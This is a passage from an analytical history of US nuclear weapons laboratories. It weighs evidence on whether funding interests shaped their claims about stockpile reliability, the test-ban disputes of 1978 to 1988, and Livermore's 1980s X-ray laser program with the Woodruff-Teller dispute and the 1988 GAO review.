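The argument that the laboratories can profit from doubts about their warheads dates from the start of stockpile stewardship. In *No Serious Problems*, written for Tri-Valley CAREs, Mello (1995) distinguished a warhead's reliability, which is a technical property, from people's confidence in it, which depends on what experts say because almost nobody can check a warhead personally. When experts at the laboratories report a problem, confidence falls even if the problem is trivial or imaginary, and the same experts can then offer to restore confidence through research. Mello concluded that the plans for stewardship owed less to worries about the weapons than to "concerns regarding the reliability of funding."

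That argument shows that the laboratories had an opportunity to exaggerate doubts, but not that they did so. A real fault would also lower confidence and lead to a request for money, so the critics needed evidence that the doubts were excessive. Mello relied mainly on a Sandia study of thirty years of stockpile records. It found no weapon that the military had retired primarily because of age. Of some 300 problems, half had no effect on reliability and at least another 40% had only a slight one. Fewer than one in ten would have cut the chance of reaching the certified yield by 10% or more, and Mello wrote that the laboratories had fixed all of those. The study is more credible because it came from a weapons laboratory and weakened the case for spending more on weapons research, though Sandia had less at stake in research on the explosive package than Los Alamos and Livermore.

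Mello proposed instead to inspect the warheads, replace worn parts with faithful copies and leave the tested designs alone. Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist, had already concluded in a report to Congress that such remanufacture was feasible. In 1994 JASON endorsed copying pits as exactly as possible instead of trying to improve them. On this view, the country needed good production engineers more than it needed the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser then expected to cost $2 billion.

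Civiak (2000), in *Managing the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*, worked out what the alternatives might cost. He had overseen the stewardship budget at the White House's Office of Management and Budget until 1999, so he knew the program well, although he too was writing for Tri-Valley CAREs. Under "remanufacturing", the government would replace all the parts of every warhead on a schedule, about every 25 or 30 years for the nuclear explosive package. Under "curatorship", it would replace parts only after strong evidence that they had decayed or soon would. Civiak estimated the annual costs for the following five to ten years, in millions of dollars:

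| | Stockpile stewardship | Remanufacturing | Curatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 2,150 | 1,275 | 700 |
| Inspection and testing of parts | 725 | 725 | 730 |
| Manufacturing | 1,725 | 1,675 | 1,050 |
| Other | 300 | 250 | 220 |
| Total | 4,900 | 3,925 | 2,700 |

The curatorship proposal would have cut spending by 45% without cutting inspections, with two-thirds of the saving coming from science and technology. Remanufacturing would have saved only 20%, because the factories would have stayed nearly as busy. Curatorship therefore threatened the laboratories more than remanufacturing did, although critics often mention the two together.

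Civiak also wrote that before 1995, officials assumed a warhead remained reliable unless inspections or other evidence revealed a problem. He charged that the laboratories then prompted the government to require an annual statement of confidence, and used it to justify research on problems that nobody had observed. He added that current and former laboratory employees helped set the military requirements, and that a new requirement often appeared because a laboratory believed it could develop a new capability. If he was right, the laboratories had some influence over the standard for warheads as well as the judgment of whether warheads met it. Civiak had inside knowledge, but his account is still one opponent's interpretation of the laboratories' motives.

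### The laboratories' reply

The laboratories and NNSA answer that inspectors can find a crack or a patch of corrosion, but someone still has to work out whether it would keep the warhead from exploding properly. Without nuclear tests, that takes experiments, computer models and people who can interpret them. Some faults may also be too subtle for routine inspection, and it is better to predict them than to wait until they appear.

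Civiak's own figures partly support this reply. Inspectors took apart about eleven warheads of each type each year, but on average they examined in detail and destructively tested the nuclear explosive package of only one. At that rate, they would need 22 years to examine the 22 packages required for a 90% chance of catching a flaw that randomly affects one package in ten. Aging is easier to detect because it tends to affect most warheads of the same type and age, so examining a single package may be enough to reveal it. But a manufacturing flaw in a small batch could go unnoticed for decades.

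He recognized a related weakness in curatorship, that a warhead may already have stopped working properly by the time inspectors see that a part has decayed. He therefore rated curatorship "good" on reliability, the same as the Energy Department's program, and rated only remanufacturing and a return to testing "superior". He preferred curatorship largely for reasons of cost and arms control. He also counted its poor rating for modernizing weapons as an advantage, though readers who want modern weapons would disagree.

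Copying old parts has also proved harder than some critics expected. Mello wrote that Los Alamos would be able to make pits for the W88 warhead in fiscal 1996, and that its managers had said they could produce a working pit in three days in an emergency. Los Alamos did not deliver a certified W88 pit to the stockpile until 2007. The delay need not mean that the physics was difficult, because Mello expected quality control to take most of the time, but a program that relies on replacement parts still depends on how well the factory can make them.

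The stockpile is also older now. The average warhead was about fifteen years old in 2000, and the records the critics relied on covered about thirty years. The last pit for a new weapon left the factory in 1989, so nearly all the pits in today's warheads are at least 37 years old. The good record of younger weapons is encouraging, but it cannot establish how weapons this old will behave.

None of this shows how much science the country needs. Kidder and Richard Garwin, another former weapons designer, were the best-known supporters of remanufacturing. Civiak reports that both wanted to keep a strong science program, mainly to preserve a community of people who understood the weapons. They therefore disagreed with the laboratories more about the program's size and purpose than about whether to have one.

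GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026) accepts that NNSA relies on unique facilities and skilled staff to look after the stockpile without explosive tests. In 2024 NNSA listed 46 investments in scientific facilities over twenty years, but it did not fully assess the cost of the staff, equipment and materials to go with them. It told GAO in August 2026 that it would finish that analysis by the end of 2027. The laboratories can reasonably say they need advanced science, but Congress cannot yet check whether the spending matches that need.

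### Influence on programs and influence on assessments

There is decent evidence that money affects what the laboratories and their contractors argue for. The Sandia case involved an effort to keep a contract, Civiak describes laboratories that used a yearly review to promote research, and NNSA saw enough risk to ban advocacy in the assessment reports. None of these examples shows a director changing a finding about a warhead for money.

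Evidence that financial interests had biased an assessment would have to be specific, such as a letter that departs from the laboratory's own technical reports without a technical reason, or an uncertainty estimate that grows before a budget request and shrinks afterward with no new data. GAO reported no such evidence after reviewing the assessments, but its job was to describe the process, not to audit the physics. Because the letters are classified, the lack of public evidence is only weakly reassuring.

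The critics' most suggestive example is a change of position by managers at the two design laboratories, who argued in the late 1980s that the stockpile would become unacceptably unreliable without nuclear tests. By 1995, when the government was offering them a large program of experiments and computing, they agreed they could maintain the stockpile without testing. Mello took this as a sign that the earlier warnings had been wrong and that the new ones served to promote the program. But the managers could also have changed their minds because the program was expected to provide some of the information they had previously obtained from tests, or because the government had made a test ban its goal and they had to work within it.

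## The test-ban disputes of 1978 to 1988

The weapons laboratories argued to President Carter in 1978, and to Congress in 1987, that the United States could not keep its warheads reliable for long without nuclear tests. Both times, physicists with long experience at the laboratories told the government the opposite.

### The directors and President Carter

A 1963 treaty had pushed nuclear testing underground. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported that treaty on several conditions, including an aggressive test program and the upkeep of the weapons laboratories. On May 20, 1978, President Carter decided to seek a five-year ban on underground tests as well.

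On June 15, Energy Secretary James Schlesinger brought Harold Agnew, the director of Los Alamos, and Roger Batzel, the director of Livermore, to meet Carter, and both directors objected to a total test ban. In Physics Today, the Livermore physicist DeWitt (1983) quoted Batzel's position that the credibility of US nuclear weapons "cannot be assured for long without nuclear testing."

Agnew had been more precise in an April letter to Representative Jack Kemp. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which favored the ban, quoted parts of the letter in its newsletter. Agnew expected that with "ample money," no restrictions on materials and good non-nuclear testing, the country could maintain the existing stockpile for at least ten years, twice as long as the proposed ban. He thought the most significant reason to keep testing was to preserve the ability to design and develop weapons.

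The ten-year estimate deserves extra weight because it weakened Agnew's own case, whereas his main objection matched his laboratory's interests. When FAS's director, Jeremy Stone, visited Los Alamos that year, 6,000 of the town's 20,000 people worked at the laboratory, and he reported that managers expected to cut staff whenever they lost work to Livermore. A government may well want to keep its weapon designers, but testing for that reason is different from testing out of fear that the warheads will stop working.

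Agnew later said of the meeting, "We influenced Carter with facts," and added that the president had been planning to introduce the treaty. Progress toward a treaty slowed gradually after the visit, although DeWitt, who reported Agnew's remark, wrote that it stopped. In October FAS still thought the government wanted to ban all tests and that officials were arguing over whether the ban should last five years or three. Talks with the Soviet Union and Britain continued until 1980, by which time the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had wrecked relations with Moscow.

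The meeting and the directors' opposition are well documented. The claim that the directors changed Carter's mind rests mostly on Agnew's word, and he had an obvious reason to believe he was influential. FAS also reported that Livermore had apparently felt obliged to tell the Joint Chiefs it would resist a total ban that the Chiefs were ready to accept. If that is right, the laboratory was doing more than answering technical questions, though FAS was itself campaigning for a ban.

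### The reply from former Los Alamos leaders

On August 15, 1978, Norris Bradbury, Carson Mark and Richard Garwin wrote to Carter that the Energy Department could keep the stockpile working without nuclear tests for as long as anyone wanted. Bradbury had directed Los Alamos from 1945 to 1970, Mark had headed its theoretical division from 1947 to 1973, and Garwin had been a consultant to the laboratory since 1950. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had worked at or advised Los Alamos since the Second World War, endorsed the letter. FAS printed it in its October 1978 newsletter, titled *Sunset Law on Federal Employees* after an unrelated lead article.

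The three men wrote that the laboratories had almost always checked the stockpile by taking warheads apart and examining the pieces. Hardly any of the faults found this way had needed a nuclear test to resolve. Engineers could rebuild the faulty part exactly, or with a small change, such as a new protective coating, that experienced people had reviewed. They could also replace the whole explosive package with another design that the laboratories had already tested.

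The letter also explained why well-informed people disagreed. The laboratories were constantly making warheads more efficient, cheaper in nuclear materials or safer to handle. After enough untested improvements, nobody could be sure that a warhead still worked. The writers had taken part in such work and enjoyed it, but they would stop it under a test ban. They also answered the objection that safety rules might outlaw old materials such as asbestos or beryllium. The few workers who handled these materials, they wrote, could wear plastic suits with an outside air supply.

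Donald Kerr, who ran the Energy Department's weapons programs, had said publicly that the country would still need occasional tests. When FAS questioned him, he conceded that no weapon in the stockpile had deteriorated too far to work properly. He worried more that "real life pressures and fallible human nature" would lead the government to field new designs or badly reasoned changes. Kerr was therefore defending tests partly as a check on the weapons establishment's judgment, which is a better argument than deterioration. He became director of Los Alamos the following year.

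Bradbury and Mark had little to lose from a test ban, since both had left their posts, but they weren't impartial. Bradbury already favored the ban, and both men had reason to think well of the warheads they were vouching for, many of which dated from their own time at Los Alamos. They had also missed several years of recent design work. Their letter is most persuasive where they concede that the country would have to give up improving its weapons.

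### Hugh DeWitt's criticism

DeWitt had spent 26 years at Livermore, where he studied plasmas, or ionized gases. He said the laboratories had long acted as a lobby. In 1957, for example, Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, the physicists most closely associated with Livermore's founding, told President Eisenhower that further testing would produce "clean" bombs without fallout within seven years. DeWitt noted that the country still had no such bombs 26 years later.

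His most useful evidence came from Major General William Hoover, who oversaw weapons work at the Energy Department and was trying to help the laboratories. Hoover had told a friendly congressional subcommittee that the weapons complex resembled a corporation of about 35,000 people, with warheads as its "product line." Its investment strategy called for more underground tests and about 15% more people in research and development than a couple of years earlier. Hoover was partly joking, but he was also asking for money, and a test ban would have ended a large part of the business he described.

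DeWitt also responded to the argument that replacement materials might become unavailable when manufacturers changed products or closed. He asked why the laboratories had produced the proven designs if they were that sensitive to small changes. He answered that the laboratories had never seriously expected testing to end, so they saw no need to design warheads that could be reliably rebuilt decades later. The military shared responsibility, since it set the requirements and did not add one for endurance and ease of copying until 1982.

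Some officials in Washington were claiming that the Soviet Union had broken an agreed limit on the size of underground tests, which would have been a convenient argument for opponents of new restrictions. DeWitt wrote that people at the laboratories were honest and did not believe the claim. He cited Michael May, a former Livermore director and an opponent of the test ban, who had said that classified studies found no evidence of cheating. May's statement went against his own side's interest, which suggests that a laboratory can lobby hard for a policy and still report a particular fact accurately.

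DeWitt took a professional risk by criticizing his employer in print, which makes his account of the laboratories' attitudes more credible, but not his predictions. He thought a treaty banning tests above one kiloton would put the laboratories "effectively out of business," but they stopped testing altogether nine years later and their budgets eventually grew.

### Two reports from Livermore

In March 1987 five representatives and Senator Edward Kennedy asked Batzel to let Livermore's Ray Kidder study whether past faults showed a need for nuclear tests. They also asked whether inspection, non-nuclear testing and remanufacture would be enough to keep the stockpile reliable. Batzel agreed and promised Kidder access to the relevant materials. He also had George Miller, the head of Livermore's weapons program, prepare a separate report.

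Neither side had picked a neutral author. Kidder was already disputing a 1983 report by J. W. Rosengren, who argued that a test ban would badly damage the country's ability to keep its weapons reliable, so the members of Congress could guess what Kidder would conclude. Miller managed the work that a ban would disrupt, and his co-authors were the laboratory's arms control manager and a deputy leader of one of its design divisions. Still, the laboratory published a dissenting employee's opinion alongside the managers' opinion, which gave Congress something the annual assessment does not normally provide.

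Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987) argued in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability* that tests were necessary. They thought inspection and remanufacture would probably suffice in the short term, but their answer for the longer term was "a definite 'no'." One-third of the designs that had entered the stockpile since 1958 had later needed nuclear tests to resolve problems. In three-quarters of those cases, the laboratories had found the problem only because they were still testing. Most other faults had not required a test, but the people who judged the repairs had learned to do so by testing.

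They also rejected the idea that a factory could make an exact copy of an old warhead. Batches of material vary, suppliers close, and skilled workers fill gaps in the written instructions without recording what they did. A future designer with no test experience would have to decide which of the resulting differences mattered.

*Maintaining the U.S. Stockpile of Nuclear Weapons* (Kidder, 1987) is an abridged version of a classified study. Kidder examined 14 designs that opponents of a test ban had often cited and concluded that their problems had "little if any relevance" to keeping the 1987 stockpile reliable. He found the existing warheads robust enough that the country could rely on remanufactured ones without test explosions. He thought this would take preparation, and recommended a program with its own funds to prepare for a ban and secure the necessary materials.

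As independent support, Miller and colleagues cited a committee appointed by the president of the University of California. Its members had spent many days with the designers and agreed that testing had been necessary to maintain full confidence. But the university held the contracts for both design laboratories, and the committee had learned much of what it knew from the people whose judgment was in question. Its one observation that helped the critics was that the laboratories could design more robust warheads if the military gave endurance a high priority.

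### How the same records supported both conclusions

The managers listed 15 problem designs among the 41 that the two laboratories had fielded since 1958. By their own account, nine of the 15 had entered the stockpile by 1964. The laboratories had developed many of those nine around the time of the 1958 to 1961 test moratorium, when the United States fielded seven new designs without being able to test them.

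The W47, a warhead for the Polaris submarine missile, shows what could go wrong under the moratorium. Its designers had not managed to make it safe if an accident set off its explosive at a single point. Because they could not test a better version, they added a mechanical safety device. The device corroded, and inspectors found that it would have turned a large and growing share of the warheads into duds. The laboratory replaced the primary with a safer one and tested the result.

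Miller and colleagues thought the W47 showed the harm that a test ban can do. Kidder thought it showed the danger of fielding a warhead before testing it properly. He gave the W47, W45 and W52 as examples of this in *Stockpile reliability and nuclear test bans*, a reply to Rosengren. The distinction matters because the proposal in the 1980s was to keep tested warheads, and nobody needed to field new ones.

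The managers reasonably replied that experts had considered each of these warheads adequately tested when it entered the stockpile, so it was too easy to call a design inadequately tested after it had failed. A typical warhead type went through fewer than ten nuclear tests in its development and service life, far too few to cover every condition. For his category to be meaningful, Kidder needed a standard that an engineer could apply before a warhead failed.

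The W45 was already in service when the laboratories first tested it in an aged condition, and it gave half the expected yield. Later, they routinely tested a production version of each new warhead, sometimes after adding the effects of age or extreme temperatures, and by 1987 this was something like a standard. Kidder's case was fairly strong for the older failures, because the laboratories had since started looking for those kinds of fault.

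The W80 cruise missile warhead is harder for Kidder to dismiss. Its designers had run successful nuclear tests, computer models and non-nuclear experiments, including some at low temperature. Then they did a nuclear test at the lowest temperature the warhead might experience in service, and the primary gave only a small fraction of its expected yield, too little to ignite the second stage. They changed the design and a second cold test succeeded, but years later they still could not reproduce the failure from basic physics.

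The managers counted the W80 among designs that needed tests after deployment, even though, by their own account, the failure came just before the warhead entered the stockpile. They also counted the W79 artillery shell, which the laboratory had knowingly fielded with a simpler part and a reduced capability. Without those two and the nine early designs, four of the 15 remain: the B61 bomb, the W68, the W84 and a warhead they could not name publicly.

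These choices change the apparent risk considerably. The managers said that three of the 11 newest designs in the 1987 arsenal, or 27%, had needed additional tests. Only one of those three, the W84, had an unexpected fault after it entered service, which lowers the figure to 9%. The B61, another of the 11, had also turned out to be sensitive to cold, and including it raises the figure to 18%. There are too few cases for any of these percentages to predict future problems reliably.

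The two sides disagreed most directly over the W68, the warhead for the Poseidon submarine missile. Inspectors found that its explosive was decomposing and damaging the detonators. Livermore rebuilt the warheads with a more stable explosive that it had tested during the original development, and changed some other parts because their suppliers had gone out of business. A test of a rebuilt warhead under extreme conditions gave less yield than the designers expected, and they never found out why.

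Miller and colleagues concluded that even experienced designers couldn't rely on a rebuilt warhead without testing it. Kidder maintained that neither finding nor correcting the W68's fault had required a test. The managers' own account partly supports him: inspectors found the decay, Livermore could have rebuilt the warheads with the old explosive at great expense, and the disappointing yield was still acceptable. But because of the test, Livermore advised the Navy not to relax a burdensome maintenance schedule.

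Part of the disagreement came from counting different things. Bradbury, Garwin and Mark had said that faults found by inspection hardly ever needed a nuclear test, while the managers drew most of their examples from faults found by nuclear tests. Both statements could be largely true. If so, a country that gave up testing would repair nearly every fault it found but miss some that inspection could not reveal. How many it would miss was a matter of judgment. The managers had an interest in a high estimate, and Kidder had already publicly committed himself to a low one.

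Kidder did not oppose every nuclear test. In 1991 he estimated how many tests the United States would need to add certain safety features to its warheads, and he updated the estimate that December in *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons* (Kidder 1991). This fits his earlier position, since adding a feature changes a tested design.

### The forecast and the record since 1992

Miller and colleagues defined the short term as the time the designers' expertise would take to decay without tests, which they thought could be as little as three to five years. They based this estimate on the moratorium, when the laboratories began to lose skilled people after three years. The last US test was in September 1992, so the three to five years ended between 1995 and 1997.

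The directors have nevertheless continued to report in their yearly letters that no test is needed. Los Alamos certified its new W88 pits without one. Miller himself directed Livermore from 2006 to 2011, so he had to sign several of those letters. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) found that the laboratories had discovered and resolved significant problems in the stockpile, although they had trouble maintaining their facilities and workforce. It cited those successes as evidence that the country could keep a reliable stockpile without testing.

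That seems to count against the forecast, though the moratorium was a poor guide to the period after 1992, when the government paid for a large substitute program, stockpile stewardship. Miller and colleagues had asked for some of its main elements in 1987, including better computers, a fusion facility and larger facilities for non-nuclear explosive experiments. They had predicted that these would slow the loss of expertise but not stop it.

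The heavy spending also makes it hard to say that the other side was right. Bradbury, Garwin and Mark had described a program of inspection and rebuilding. Kidder still preferred remanufacture in 1997, when he criticized the government's plans in an article that FAS's *Reports by Ray Kidder* summarizes. Because the government chose the expensive program, nobody knows whether a modest one would have worked as well.

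A more serious difficulty is that the evidence of success comes largely from the laboratories. If the designers' judgment had decayed, they might not notice, and they would write letters as confident as before. Some officials recognized this early. Before a hearing published as the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Safety and Reliability of the U.S. Nuclear Deterrent* (1997), senior laboratory and Energy Department officials told committee staff that they hoped stockpile stewardship would be good enough. One said there was not yet an acceptable answer to the question "How do we know that we have failed?"

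Schlesinger, who had taken the directors to see Carter, testified at that hearing. He pointed out that the government had asked the laboratories how to sustain confidence in the warheads given a commitment not to test, not how to maximize confidence, which would have required periodic tests. An honest expert can answer the two questions differently, which may explain some of the change in the managers' position that Mello attributed to their budgets. The laboratories had not abandoned the old argument. Bruce Tarter, then Livermore's director, submitted the 1987 managers' report for the hearing record, and the appendix's list of documents does not include Kidder's report.

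It also takes more than five years for a generation of designers to retire. A designer who was 30 at the last test in 1992 is now about 64. For much of the time since, people with test experience could still check the work of those without it. Miller and colleagues worried most about what would happen after the experienced designers had gone, and the laboratories are only now reaching that point.

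### Statements since October 2025

President Trump's October 2025 order to resume testing put officials in an unusual position, because he now appeared to want tests that the people responsible for the warheads did not say they needed. Within days, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the planned tests would exercise weapon systems without a nuclear explosion.

Wright later assured senators that the warheads need no explosive testing. His assurance is somewhat more credible because he serves the president who gave the order, and a doubt about the warheads would have given that order a technical justification.

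A laboratory director could truthfully report that existing warheads don't need a test and still want to test for other reasons. Agnew's main reason in 1978 was to keep designers in practice. In 1987 Miller and colleagues gave three more reasons besides reliability, which were to modernize weapons, to measure the effects of nuclear explosions on military equipment, and to explore what rivals might build.

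If the United States exploded a warhead, the test would be the first direct check in more than three decades on the assessors' predictions for a whole weapon. One success would not show that the warhead works in all conditions. The original W80 passed its earlier nuclear tests and failed only when the designers tested it in the cold.

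## The X-ray laser claims of the 1980s

In the 1980s Livermore tried to develop a laser that would draw its energy from a nuclear explosion and destroy Soviet missiles in flight. Because the laser was a research program rather than a warhead in the stockpile, no director ever certified it. But the laboratory still had to report its progress to officials in Washington who helped decide its funding. The manager responsible for the laser came to believe that two colleagues were exaggerating its progress. He wanted to correct them in writing, but Roger Batzel, the director who had argued against President Carter's test ban, preferred that he not do so.

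### A laser powered by a bomb

The designers planned to surround a nuclear explosive with rods of laser material. Energy from the explosion would make each rod emit an intense beam of X-rays in the instant before the explosion destroyed it. If the rods pointed at different targets, one bomb might destroy many missiles. Livermore called its first concept Excalibur and set a goal for its brightness, the power it would deliver into a given angle. In 1984 the laboratory's theorists proposed Super-Excalibur, with a much higher brightness goal.

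President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a program to defend the country against missiles, gave the X-ray laser work a possible use. In December 1983, the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that Livermore was studying the laser as a defense against a salvo of about 1,000 missiles.

Livermore could test the laser only by exploding a bomb under the Nevada desert, and the results were secret. Outside physicists could discuss whether the idea was possible in principle, but they could not learn how bright the beam had been. Secrecy restrained these physicists more than it did the laser's advocates. In the Los Angeles Times' *Pssst. Want to Know a Secret?*, a journalist recalled meeting Edward Teller, Livermore's co-founder, at San Jose airport in April 1985, eager to share good news about a secret test two weeks earlier. A critic would have needed the classified measurements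 to dispute that news.

GAO's *SDI Program* (1986) reports that the Defense Department was providing Livermore with $20 million for the laser in fiscal 1986, in addition to a classified sum from the Energy Department. The Defense Department also proposed to transfer another $62 million to the three weapons laboratories, mostly for Livermore. The Energy Department argued that the country had to do the research itself to judge what the Soviets might build. That was a reason to fund the program even if the laser never became a weapon, so its supporters did not need to promise success.

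### Teller's letters and Woodruff's replies

Roy Woodruff ran nuclear design at Livermore from 1980 and all its defense systems work from February 1984. Teller was by then a consultant to the laboratory, where his protégé Lowell Wood was a physicist. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) quotes much of what the three men wrote.

On December 22, 1983, days after an encouraging nuclear test, Teller wrote to George Keyworth, the president's science adviser, that three measured factors were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. Woodruff drafted a letter to Keyworth that changed the phrase to "solid qualitative agreement", a weaker claim. He also wanted to say that the laser was not ready for engineering, because the laboratory still had to do critical experiments to judge whether a weapon was feasible.

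Batzel saw no need for the letter. He told GAO that Keyworth was a knowledgeable physicist who had been briefed on the program and knew Teller to be a "technical optimist." Batzel was probably right about Keyworth. Four weeks before Teller's letter, Keyworth had warned a White House colleague in a memo that Teller's commitment to X-ray lasers "tends to constrain his objectivity" (Reagan Library, *Teller, Edward Meeting with Poindexter 11/29/1983*).

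Woodruff also weakened his own objection in a January 1984 memo to Keyworth and others. He described two of the three factors as being "in excellent quantitative agreement with predictions," wording at least as strong as Teller's. The more serious disagreement was over whether the laser was ready for "engineering." Teller explained that, as a theoretical physicist, he thought the basic question was whether an X-ray laser could work at all, and that only engineering remained once a test had answered it. But an official deciding on a budget could easily take "ready for engineering" to mean that the laboratory knew how to build a weapon. George Miller, who later succeeded Woodruff, told GAO that the laser had not been ready for engineering in 1983 and still was not.

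Teller wrote two more letters on December 28, 1984, one to Paul Nitze, an arms control negotiator, and one to Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser. Batzel had trusted Keyworth to read Teller correctly because Keyworth was a physicist, but neither Nitze nor McFarlane was. Teller told Nitze that a single laser "the size of an executive desk" could potentially shoot down every Soviet land-based missile. He was describing Super-Excalibur, which the laboratory had not yet tried in a nuclear test.

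In a draft reply to Nitze, Woodruff wrote that at its current level of funding, Livermore could not reach even Excalibur's brightness in the twentieth century. It might do so with about $150 million a year for several years, but a complete weapon would take longer and cost several billion dollars more. He thought a weapon like the one Teller described was "not impossible, but very unlikely."

This time Batzel objected to the request for money. He told GAO that he had no problem with Woodruff's comments on the laser, but that a laboratory manager should seek funds through the Energy Department, not from Nitze. That was a fair criticism of one part of the letter, and Woodruff could have met it by deleting the figures. Instead Batzel wanted him to make his case in person. Woodruff spent about two hours with Nitze on February 7, 1985, and went through Teller's letter in detail, but left nothing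 in writing.

Woodruff never corrected the letter to McFarlane, because he assumed Batzel would object to that as well. When he met two of McFarlane's staff later that month, they did not discuss the laser. Woodruff had an interest in the program, since he ran it and his draft requested money to continue it. But his low opinion of its chances of success went against that interest, which makes his opinion more credible than his request for money.

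### Wood's briefing and the faulty measurements

In April 1985 Wood briefed William Casey, the director of the CIA. Woodruff disputed Wood's claims about the laser's energy, its efficiency and the number of beams it could aim independently. He could not arrange a meeting with Casey, but he gave his views to most of the other officials who had received copies of the briefing.

The energy and efficiency figures came from test results that Livermore soon had to revise. One instrument relied on beryllium reflectors that shone when the laser struck them. George Maenchen, a Livermore scientist, had pointed out that heat from the bomb could make the reflectors give off their own signal. Los Alamos used a different method in an August 1984 test and reportedly found little or no sign that the laser was working.

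Livermore briefed SDI officials on its results in June 1985 and gave them revised data in July. In 1986 GAO concluded that the instrument had no "design flaw" but that past calculations of the laser's absolute power had been inaccurate. GAO could not publicly explain why it had ruled out a design flaw, because the explanation was classified. It had interviewed the reviewers and critics named in a newspaper story, who were participants in the program or peer reviewers, not outside critics. They generally supported the program, and none doubted that the laser had worked to some degree.

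Livermore's internal checks worked better on the measurements than on the letters. Its scientists found the measurement error, and the laboratory told its sponsor within about a month of presenting the wrong figures.

The White House also had its own skeptic. On June 11, 1985, a few hours before Teller was due to see Reagan, Keyworth (1985) warned the chief of staff in *Dr. Edward Teller's Visit With the President* about "rather startling claims" by Wood. He said it was uncertain whether the laser was feasible and predicted that Teller would ask for $50 million to $80 million for tests. McFarlane received a copy, so he was eventually warned, but more than five months after Teller's letter and not by Livermore. Reagan wrote in his diary that evening that Congress was cutting research funds "at a critical moment."

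### Woodruff's resignation and grievance

Woodruff resigned his post on October 29, 1985. In April 1987 he sent a formal letter of grievance to David Gardner, the president of the University of California. The Los Angeles Times' *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* (1987) quotes the letter. Woodruff wrote that staying on would have lent his own credibility to Teller's and Wood's claims, and that Batzel had downgraded him to an entry-level analyst and ordered that he get no work that would make him visible.

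The university, which ran Livermore, did little about the technical complaint. The reporter Deborah Blum wrote in Physics and Society (1989), an American Physical Society newsletter, that Woodruff met a senior vice president before the 1986 summit between Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev and warned him that the White House was getting biased information. The official acknowledged that he had not passed the warning on. James Kane, the university's liaison to the laboratories and a former laboratory employee, called the dispute "a valid difference of opinion." Another university employee suggested advising Woodruff to rewrite his complaint so that it would look too bureaucratic to interest a television program.

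The Energy Department asked George Dacey, a former president of Sandia, and John Foster, a former director of Livermore, to investigate. Both found Teller and Wood optimistic but accepted that they had spoken as individuals, although Teller had used Livermore's letterhead in 1983. Dacey thought that Batzel had the authority to ask Woodruff not to put his objections in writing, but conceded that the record would have been more complete with them. Foster reported that the officials who received the claims did not feel misled. This is weak evidence, because people who were misled may not know it or may not want to admit it.

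Woodruff had wanted to keep the matter inside the university, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Star Wars’ Critic Called to Washington*. In October 1987 a group of scientists, most of them opposed to SDI, obtained his letter anonymously and released it. Woodruff called the release "totally inappropriate," but within days Representative George Brown had invited him to Washington and congressional investigators had started work. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress Probes Report That Teller Gave Misleading ‘Star Wars’ Data* reported that the university also promised him a job of "suitable" status. His internal grievance had brought no such result in six months.

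### The 1988 review

Brown asked GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, how Livermore had presented the program to Congress, the administration and the public. They agreed to narrow the task to comparing what Teller and Wood had told officials with what the laboratory's "official channel", including Woodruff, had told the same people. GAO staff searched laboratory records from 1981 to 1987 and interviewed scientists.

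| Claim that Woodruff disputed | What GAO found |
|---|---|
| Test results agreed quantitatively with predictions | Woodruff had said much the same about two of the three factors |
| The laser was ready for engineering | Woodruff had told officials that more experiments were needed; Miller agreed with him |
| Livermore could reach Excalibur's brightness in the foreseeable future | Laboratory estimates from 1982 to 1984 generally agreed, but assumed funding that never came |
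| Super-Excalibur might be possible within a few years | The laboratory had mentioned the goal but given no date |
| One desk-sized laser could destroy all Soviet land-based missiles | GAO did not look for similar statements |
| The laser could have a certain number of aimable beams | Miller had told the Energy Department something similar that month |
| Tests had reached a certain energy and efficiency | The figures matched results that Livermore later revised |

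GAO concluded that statements made through the official channel were similar to most of those Woodruff objected to, and that Livermore's scientists disagreed about whether the statements were accurate. It did not decide whether either side was right. It used information from the official channel as its standard without checking it, did not try to find out what anyone had said in meetings, and did not examine Woodruff's grievance.

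This kind of comparison can show that people at one laboratory gave similar accounts, but not that the accounts were true. Woodruff and the program's officials began mentioning Super-Excalibur's brightness goal shortly after Teller's December 1984 letters, so some of the similarity may reflect Teller's influence. The estimates for Excalibur were also hard to refute because each depended on money the laboratory had not received, so supporters could blame the budget if the laser was late.

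The review still shows that the laboratory's managers had been optimistic too, which weakens the simplest version of Woodruff's story, that two enthusiasts misled Washington while the managers stayed cautious. But the only claim GAO did not compare with laboratory records was the most dramatic one, about the desk-sized laser. When a House committee asked in 1986 whether any data supported that claim, Batzel answered that there were none.

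In 1989, Representative Pete Stark demanded that GAO retract the report, calling it misleading and biased. According to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989), GAO refused. It acknowledged that some of the scientists might have since changed their minds, but said it had accurately reported what they told it.

### The laboratory's defense

Batzel pointed out that Teller had included many qualifications in his letters and had proposed nothing that broke the laws of physics. Teller had told McFarlane, for instance, that success would take "considerable luck." Batzel also said that no data refuted the desk-sized laser, but the same is true of almost any untested weapon, and it gives an official no reason to expect the weapon to work.

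Paul Brown, Livermore's arms control manager, offered a broader defense of the laboratory in Physics and Society. Livermore's analysts had criticized every proposed way of basing the MX missile while the laboratory was designing the missile's warhead. In 1987 Miller told Congress that a defense using rockets in space would need ten times as many rockets against a modernized Soviet force. The MX example is the better evidence of independence because that criticism could have lost Livermore work, whereas the rockets were an alternative to the laboratory's own laser.

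Brown nevertheless thought Woodruff was right to worry about how the claims had reached policymakers. He wanted more internal peer review of technical ideas that could affect national policy, so that officials could consult the results while scientists remained free to speak. He also argued that the dispute might have stayed hidden at a laboratory not run by a university.

Soon after GAO released its report, Energy Secretary John Herrington said at Livermore, "I put my money on Dr. Teller," as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*. He wanted scientists to argue out such disputes inside the laboratory, which Woodruff had tried to do for almost four years before his letter leaked.

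### Who could correct the record

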